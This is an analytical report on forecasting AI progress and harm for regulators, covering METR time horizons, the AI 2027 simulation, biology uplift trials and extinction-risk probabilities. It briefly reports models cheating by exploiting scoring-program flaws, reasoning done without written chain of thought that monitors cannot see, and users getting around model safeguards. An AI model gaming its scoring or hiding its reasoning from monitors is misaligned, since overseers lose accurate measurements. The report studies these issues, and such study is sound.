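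Most of the errors on benchmarks were underestimates. Raising every forecast by a fixed amount would have helped with MATH and Cybench, but it would have spoiled a nearly perfect forecast on RE-Bench and increased the errors on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. It is safer for a regulator to ask groups with different expectations, compare their medians with a simple extrapolation of the trend, and find out why they differ. Where they differ by a factor of four, as on the Olympiad, the regulator should not base the rule on the choice of panel.

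## Extending measured trends and simulating AI progress

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast did no better than a simple extension of the current trend. In AI, people most often extend METR's time-horizon trend, which measures ability in hours of human work instead of points on a test. Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to build support for slowing AI development, including from US senator Bernie Sanders.

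### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts by measuring how long tasks take people. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person from about a second to more than 20 hours. For most of them, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and took the geometric mean of their successful completion times. These people were new to the work, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

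According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable human completion times for 29 percent of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are missing most often for long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more had them when METR released *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

METR then has an AI model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

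P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's figures imply an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The formula gives a 50 percent chance of success on a 12-hour task and an 80 percent chance on a 1.2-hour task. It also gives 17 percent for a 167-hour task, about a working month, but METR's longest task is under 30 hours, so no observation supports that figure.

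A model's odds of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50 percent horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In the last step, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and draws a straight line through the leading models. The slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other parts of the method but do not dispute the exponential growth. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not assume this growth.

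The doubling time depends heavily on which models METR includes. It published these values in January 2026:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR gave a 95 percent interval of 107 to 161 days for the middle figure but none for the last, which is based on the fewest models.

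In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalized large values of β, which made the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier models less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The three January doubling times predate this correction. Refitting would probably make them all somewhat longer, because the correction lowered the horizons of the strongest models and tended to raise those of the weakest.

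### From 12 hours to a working month

Suppose a legislature wants safeguards in place before any AI model reaches a 50 percent horizon of one working month (167 hours). Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings (log₂(167/12)). The three doubling times give the following dates, counting from the release of Opus 4.6, with a shorter and a longer target for comparison.

| Target | Doublings | At 89 days | At 131 days | At 196 days |
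|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 | May 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | November 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |

These dates mix a corrected horizon with uncorrected doubling times, so they are a little early. The spread between the columns matters more than this error. The choice of doubling time moves the date by three and a half months for a horizon of 24 hours, but by more than two years for a horizon of a working year. The three columns come from the same organisation's data and differ only in where the trend line starts.

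The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the middle doubling time, the trend would reach a working month in July 2026 if the true starting point were 66 hours, and in November 2027 if it were 5.3 hours. An error in the starting point shifts every later date by the same amount, while an error in the doubling time shifts later dates by more the further the trend is extended.

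An experienced forecaster allowed for faster growth, and her forecast still looked too low within weeks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but growth seemed to be speeding up, so she raised her median to 24, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40. METR then estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative, although she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Even at the slowest rate in the table, 12 hours in February becomes 38 by the end of December, close to her 80th percentile.

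Whether the faster pace will last depends on its cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a post responding to the January figures, argued that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) made up a sizable share of spending on computation. A company can no longer multiply its spending on reinforcement learning quickly once that spending takes up much of its computing budget.

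By contrast, METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, mostly because of AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The slope of the trend alone cannot show which explanation is right. If AI is mainly responsible, better models could keep increasing the pace, but if spending is, the pace should fall when budgets stop growing so quickly.

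### Where the test tasks run out

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few remained that could set an upper limit on its ability. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

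METR tried several other reasonable ways of analysing the same results.

| Analysis | 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Allowance for errors in human task times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Unpublished tasks only, with the same allowance | 5 hours 20 minutes |

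All of these lie inside the published interval, but every alternative is lower than the headline figure. The second row is odd because giving the model better results shortens its horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the formula can fit these failures only by making the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve stays above 50 percent up to longer task lengths, so failures on easy tasks raise the estimated success rate on hard ones.

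The drop on unpublished tasks came almost entirely from Opus 4.6 being unusually good at a few of the public machine-learning tasks. METR suspects that this simply shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. Training on the public tasks could also cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the solutions.

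The allowance for errors in task times is the most speculative. METR estimates that 80 percent of single human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some of the tasks with the longest recorded times therefore probably have times that are too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR simulated adding more error and extrapolated back to zero error, but it warns readers not to rely on this procedure.

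By June 2026, cheating had become a larger problem than any of these. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The difference between 11 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the middle rate. If a law had set a trigger at one working month, whether it applied to this model would have depended on how METR scored the cheating.

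People can reasonably disagree about that decision. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure makes sense if the horizon is meant to measure useful work. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, and someone worried about hidden ability would not want to assume that it couldn't.

METR had warned in May that its current suite was unreliable for measurements above 16 hours, so every date the table gives for a working month relies on a range the suite cannot measure reliably. METR's newest results, published on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, include much longer and more open-ended tasks. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*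 (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks should help to measure stronger models, but they make the new results harder to compare with the old.

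### Two other trends that moved

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks a similar trend for cybersecurity tasks. It first estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete doubled every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate gives eightfold growth and the second 34-fold. Newer models then exceeded the faster trend. The institute was right to revise its estimate, but a ministry that had used the first one to plan two years ahead would have prepared for much weaker models than those that arrived.

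Another forecast failed even faster. Researchers had measured the length of tasks that models could do without writing out intermediate steps. This ability matters for safety because people can monitor only the reasoning that a model writes down. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the researchers predicted that the task length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. The estimate is rough because Astra was close to the limit of what their tasks could measure, but even the bottom of the range is above the 7 minutes predicted for 2028.

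Both trends and Cotra's forecast were too low but, like most of the benchmark forecasts, they missed the same surge in AI ability.

### How much of the evidence comes from METR

Fabricio Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that public data were too sparse for the analysis he had planned. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Estimates of training computation existed for 43 of them and METR time horizons for 26, but only seven had both.

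The gaps follow a pattern. All 35 systems that anyone can download had an estimate of training computation, but none had a METR horizon. The other 27 systems are closed, and 19 of them had no estimate of training computation. A regulator estimating the horizon of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could learn from only the seven systems with both figures, and that sample depends largely on what companies chose to disclose.

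Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73 percent, came from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks, scoring methods and fitting choices, so a flaw in any of these could affect all 52. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that one such flaw is that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its staff's peers. If they were unusually slow or fast, every horizon would be wrong by a similar factor. This would hardly change the doubling time, but it would change the date at which a model reached any particular task length.

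The scale changed when METR replaced its first suite of tasks with Time Horizon 1.1. Costa compared seven models measured on both suites and found that one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. In METR's own figures, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old suite and 91-fold on the new one from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5.

A change of tasks could explain most of one apparent acceleration. METR's estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it changed its task suite. Dividing 165 by Costa's figure of 1.206 gives 137 days, which would account for 28 of the 34 days in that drop. METR acknowledges that the new tasks probably have a somewhat different range of difficulty, and it considers them an improvement.

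Costa's audit is a single-author preprint, and he chose the 62 systems himself, so the 73 percent describes his record and not the whole field. Seven models are also too few to link the suites precisely. His 95 percent interval, 1.02 to 1.39, barely excludes no change, and he calculates that reliably detecting a 10 percent difference would take about 31 common models. The seven-system overlap is less open to dispute, because anyone with a better record could add to it.

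### The simulation behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project used simulations based on measured trends to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do the work of the best human programmers faster and more cheaply. The rest of the AI 2027 scenario followed from this step. One version of the model started from the current time horizon, extended it to the length the authors thought a superhuman coder would need, and allowed for AI speeding up its own development. Another estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tasks, then added time for each remaining gap between that and a superhuman coder. Both versions were Monte Carlo simulations, and the authors chose the ranges for many of the inputs.

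The first version gave substantial weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T days, then n doublings take:

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 10T. The horizon therefore becomes infinite on a definite date, which an ordinary exponential never does.

The writer titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that there was little evidence for such a curve and that the forecast was very sensitive to it. A calculation with METR's figures illustrates this sensitivity. It starts from a 12-hour time horizon in February 2026 with a first doubling of 131 days, and varies only how much shorter each doubling is than the last.

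| Each doubling shorter by | Horizon of a working year | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | September 2028 | Never |
| 5 percent | May 2028 | April 2033 |
| 10 percent | January 2028 | September 2029 |
| 15 percent | October 2027 | June 2028 |

Nobody has measured this percentage, and a few noisy years of data can hardly distinguish 5 percent from 10. Like the ceiling of the logistic curve, it is poorly identified, but here the risk is forecasting too much growth.

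A forecast that assumes superexponential growth also depends mostly on the assumed curve and little on the current measurement. If models could manage only 12-second tasks in February 2026, their time horizon would be 3,600 times shorter than the measured one. With each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the last, that would delay a horizon of one working year by only 14 months. With ordinary exponential growth, the delay would be more than four years.

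The authors accepted some of titotal's criticisms and corrected the model, but they defended superexponential growth. They argue that an AI able to do any task a human can, however long, has an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. This fairly answers the complaint that an infinite horizon is absurd, but it gives no reason to think that the faster growth has already begun, or that each doubling will take 10 percent less time than the last.

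The group's revised model of December 2025 gave later dates, mainly because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Nobody had measured that speedup either, so a changed judgement about one input moved the forecast by years. METR's estimate for Anthropic later provided some evidence about the speedup. The group was right to revise its dates in response, but a legislature that had written the December dates into law would have had to amend the law every time they changed.

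Sarma and colleagues list the lack of independent validation among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. They want outside institutions, independent of AI companies, to challenge the core assumptions of influential forecasting models, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes, as researchers do in climate science and macroeconomics. They also say the field has too few forecasts whose outcomes are known, though this is less true of forecasts of test scores than it was.

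The AI 2027 model got some of this scrutiny from titotal, who could examine it because AI 2027 had published its methods and code, which many forecasters do not. But the critique appeared about two months after the scenario, when a large audience had already read the scenario, and its writers later graded it themselves. An official who relies on a simulation should not have to depend on volunteers to find its mistakes.

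### Using a trend in a rule

A trend is most useful for planning when the target is one or two doublings away and involves the same kind of task. For example, an agency that must prepare harder software tests could assume the fastest of METR's doubling times. If the slowest proved correct, the tests for the next doubling would be ready three or four months early, which would waste little effort. Planning the same way for tasks that take a working year could mean preparing more than two years too soon, with no measurements of tasks that long to show whether the trend still held.

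The kind of task matters. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. They can differ greatly within software too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is much weaker than Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would suggest. Success also varied with the work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

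Naam compares the two kinds of task at an 80 percent success rate. He uses a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's general capability index correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon. This rule predicts a horizon 33 times as long as the one he calculates from OpenAI's internal data. Part of the gap may exist because METR used people new to the project, and a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would still leave the predicted horizon about three times as long.

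Evidence about the pace of improvement on real tasks is mixed. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But OpenAI's success rate on four- to eight-hour tasks was 35 percent in October, higher than its 23 percent on two- to four-hour tasks in March, so task length at that lower level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. Employers who need dependable work should give more weight to the 80 percent result, but the faster growth at lower reliability may matter more to a regulator worried about attackers, who can try repeatedly and need to succeed only once.

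None of these series measures harm, because a time horizon bears on only the first link in the chain from capability to damage.

METR's horizon estimate would also be a poor legal trigger by itself. METR tests models selectively and usually needs at least one or two weeks for each. In August 2026 its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a horizon, so a duty that began when METR published a high value would have missed all three. Sarma and colleagues suggest a more modest trigger, in which evidence that AI can complete multiweek software projects alone would oblige officials to reassess their plans. A false alarm would then lead only to a review, and officials could examine the disputed attempts before imposing anything on the developer.

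## Forecasts of harm, tested and untestable

Researchers have tested forecasts of harm most thoroughly in biology. They asked forecasters how AI might change the risk of an epidemic, then ran an experiment on one of the steps by which a capable model could lead to an outbreak.

### A condition met five years early

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. Respondents also estimated the risk if each of 13 possible advances in AI occurred. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 percent if models could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

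Most respondents expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. Forecasters had also expected slower progress on the benchmarks.

The experts' 1.5 percent estimate was for a situation they thought unlikely. A consistent forecaster who puts the overall risk at 0.3 percent, and the risk if models have a certain skill at 1.5 percent, can give the skill at most a 20 percent chance, because 0.2 × 1.5 percent already accounts for the whole 0.3 percent. Someone who doubts that models will have the skill before 2030 may take its early arrival as a sign that all of AI is advancing very fast, and may raise the estimate for reasons that have little to do with virology. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the risk was now 1.5 percent.

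In a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent. This was slightly lower than the estimate for the test score, although making a virus is much closer to causing an epidemic than answering questions about viruses. The difference is probably too small to mean anything, but the two answers suggest that the experts had no precise model of how each skill leads to harm.

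In the influenza scenario, the median forecast fell from 1.25 to 0.4 percent if AI companies prevented users from getting around their models' refusals and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Those safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also lists the condition that the most advanced models stay closed, so the estimate may not hold once anyone can download a model this capable.

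Experience will not show in time to be useful whether the annual risk of such an epidemic is nearer 0.3 or 1.5 percent. Each year without one favours the lower figure only slightly, because the chance of such a year is 99.7 percent on one estimate and 98.5 percent on the other. It would take about 190 years without an epidemic to favour the lower figure by ten to one. A regulator who wants evidence sooner has to test the steps that lead to an epidemic.

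### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, tested whether language models help beginners with practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

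The organisers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the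 odds of success. To raise that chance to 80 percent, they would have needed at least 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

Other measurements suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 69 percent completed the cell-growing task, against 55 percent in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

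The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, errors that beginners would have struggled to spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

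### What forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the trial's results before anyone outside it knew them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives these median forecasts for the share of people completing all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
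|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, with the biosecurity experts in between. Much of the virologists' error came from overestimating beginners in general. Their two medians were only 10 points apart, compared with 8 for the superforecasters, so they were not much worse at predicting what AI would add. The groups were also small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. This one trial is not enough reason for regulators to prefer superforecasters on biology, especially since superforecasters did worse than experts at predicting AI test scores in the 2022 tournament.

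The direction of the error is more informative, because people had first underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test and then overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. Participants in the laboratory study could use o3, the same model that had matched the virologists. A forecaster who responded to the first error by expecting more from AI would have made a larger error on the second forecast.

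Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference. By then o3 had met the condition under which the earlier experts had put the risk at 1.5 percent, five times the new median. The new respondents were different people, but they were given a broader definition of an outbreak, which should have raised their estimates.

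Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. Their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent. Estimates also moved closer together, but some of this agreement may come from conformity, because respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results.

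Should a surprising result have changed their minds more? Probably not by much. The trial was too small to exclude a doubling of success, and beginners are only one of the groups who might cause an outbreak. The respondents' answers to hypothetical questions fit this view. They gave a median risk of 0.3 percent if about 5 percent of people with AI succeeded in a repeat of the trial, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if half did. These answers lie close to a straight line:

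outbreak risk (percent) ≈ 0.2 + 0.02 × success rate (percent)

On this line, the risk would still be 0.2 percent if no beginner succeeded, so most of the risk at today's success rates comes from something the trial did not measure. But the answers are hard to reconcile with the first survey, in which the respondents expected 27 percent of people with AI to succeed and put the risk at 0.3 percent. At that success rate, the line gives about 0.7 percent. Medians of separate questions need not agree exactly, but a gap this wide is a reason not to read much into the second digit of any of these numbers.

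### Novices at a computer

A second experiment seems to contradict the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that beginners with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

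The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of correct answers for each wrong one. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a smaller but still large gain of about 3.4-fold. On the virology troubleshooting test, beginners scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it. Expert virologists scored 22.2 percent, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

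The sample was small and unusual. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternately with and without AI, and 47 people with technical training did the programming tasks. Everyone knew whether they had AI, which could have affected their effort. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of the people with AI had little difficulty getting around the models' safeguards, but they base this on the absence of any sign of difficulty in what those people wrote, which is weaker evidence than an answer to a direct question.

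The effect of AI seems to have been smaller in the laboratory than in the other experiment, at least for these people and models, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If AI had raised the odds of success 4.16-fold in the laboratory, about 23 percent of the AI group would have completed the core tasks, but the upper end of the trial's interval was about 17 percent.

The most likely explanation is that a computer test requires a written answer, which a model can supply by itself. Models working alone often scored higher than the beginners who used them. In a laboratory, someone has to recognise when the model's answer is wrong and carry out many steps correctly, often over several days, and one mistake can ruin a week's work.

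One of the computer tasks supports this explanation. Both groups received the published paper describing the method they needed, and participants with AI did no better than those without it, scoring 53 percent against 58. Models may therefore help most when people lack knowledge that is available in writing. The evidence from this task is imperfect because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

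Neither experiment measures what a determined attacker could do. Participants in the laboratory trial didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as an attacker would. But they were limited to four hours a day for eight weeks, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. An attacker could take longer and learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

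The result is also getting old. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and no repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published. After learning the results, forecasters expected 7 percent of an AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. A new trial could check those forecasts within months, unlike forecasts of epidemic risk.

One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the quicker benchmark tests in between. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. A leading biology benchmark cost more, so money is less of a problem than finding people who can run the trials. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten safeguards if a later trial shows greater risk, which it cannot do for a model that people have already downloaded. The organiser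 also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building reliable filters can take months.

### From uplift to damage

Even a perfect measurement of how much AI helps novices would not give the probability of an epidemic. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) found no detailed models or data tracing the whole chain from better access to information to greater risk. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has since published attempts to fill such gaps.

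*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts test results into a yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist, using past attacks, expert judgement and rates from comparable events. Its central example assumes that AI increases the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The laboratory trial gives some idea of how far mid-2025 models were from that, since the AI group did not outperform the internet group even on tasks easier than a complete synthesis. A model like this is useful because researchers can replace the assumed uplift with a measured one without changing anything else. However, it also depends on how many capable people would want to start an epidemic, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

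Cybercrime should be easier to study because attacks happen every day, but GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports that there are few published models of how AI's hacking skills would lead to damage. It models one route in depth, in which AI helps attackers build a worm (a program that spreads by itself between computers) that destroys data on a large scale. The paper's examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, which both struck in 2017. With so few precedents, a model of worms is almost as hard to check against incidents as a model of epidemics.

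Ordinary cybercrime offers many more incidents but is also hard to use as a test. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, also from GovAI, points out that the harm accumulates over many separate incidents and that AI strengthens defenders as well as attackers. AI could even reduce damage overall. Suppose estimates of one year's damage range from $300 billion to $900 billion. If AI then adds 20 percent, the increase won't be detectable in the total. If damage falls, AI may still have made attackers more effective while helping defenders more.

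Modellers have tried to make their assumptions easier to inspect by linking the stages of an attack in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each stage depends on the stages before it. Two experts who disagree about the final damage can then see which stage they disagree about. The numbers are still mostly expert judgements, sometimes based on only two cybersecurity benchmarks, and experts have objected that some benchmark tasks have little to do with the stage they are used to estimate. There seems to be no published comparison of these models' predictions with later incidents. The four-factor cyber models described earlier could be compared this way, at least for common attacks, because they predict the number of attacks and the success rate as well as total damage, and an insurer or a police force could check each of these separately.

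### The case against extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of human extinction, because nobody can run a trial of it. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and do not object to extinction estimates as an academic exercise, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification that a reasonable sceptic could accept.

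They consider three ways of justifying a probability. The first is to use a reference class, as an insurer does when it estimates the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. No past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI to provide one. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid that nobody has seen, because they have a physical theory and observations of thousands of smaller impacts. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. The third is personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on a chart.

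Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions, which might be a reason to trust their judgement, cannot show whether they exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1 percent. Telling the two apart with 95 percent confidence would take about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, or a hundred million under a logarithmic score.

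Any sensible test would need far fewer questions. Those numbers assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions hides the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,000 are enough. Larger exaggerations are even easier to detect. Someone who gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events should expect about three to happen. If the forecasts are right, there is only a 5 percent chance that none will.

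So it is possible to catch people who exaggerate small risks. But nobody has 300 settled questions that resemble extinction by AI, and the tournament showed no link between accuracy on short-term questions and views about the distant future. The argument about track records therefore depends on the stronger argument about reference classes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured their size. They also think the logarithmic score pushes an unsure forecaster towards the top of the range, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

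This last step is weak. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. The score rewards an answer of 2.8 percent, the average of the four, which is well above the middle of the range. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise in a footnote that the score rewards the average, and suggest that the median is closer to what we mean by a belief. But a government deciding how much to spend, or anyone else comparing average losses, would still need the average, because the possibility of a 10 percent risk accounts for most of the expected harm.

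### Replies to the case

Defenders of extinction forecasts reply that the alternative to numbers is vague language. When someone calls a risk "negligible", one reader may think of one in a hundred and another of one in a million. Numbers also help people find out why they disagree. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent but would raise it to 1 percent if a large AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the power grid. Another puts it at 10 percent and would hardly change it after such an attack, because they already expect one. Comparing their estimates shows that they disagree partly about how likely the attack is, and they can settle that part by waiting to see whether it happens.

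The defenders add that forecasters often do well without a clean reference class. In December 2021 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34 percent. By 11 February their forecast had risen to about 70 percent, while some commentators were still confidently predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is fair evidence that unusual events can be forecast. But states have invaded their neighbours many times, troops were visibly gathering at the border, and the question was settled within months. None of this is true of extinction. The defenders' stronger point is that officials should use these exercises to identify early warning signs and pay less attention to the final number. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that, since they favour forecasts of milestones.

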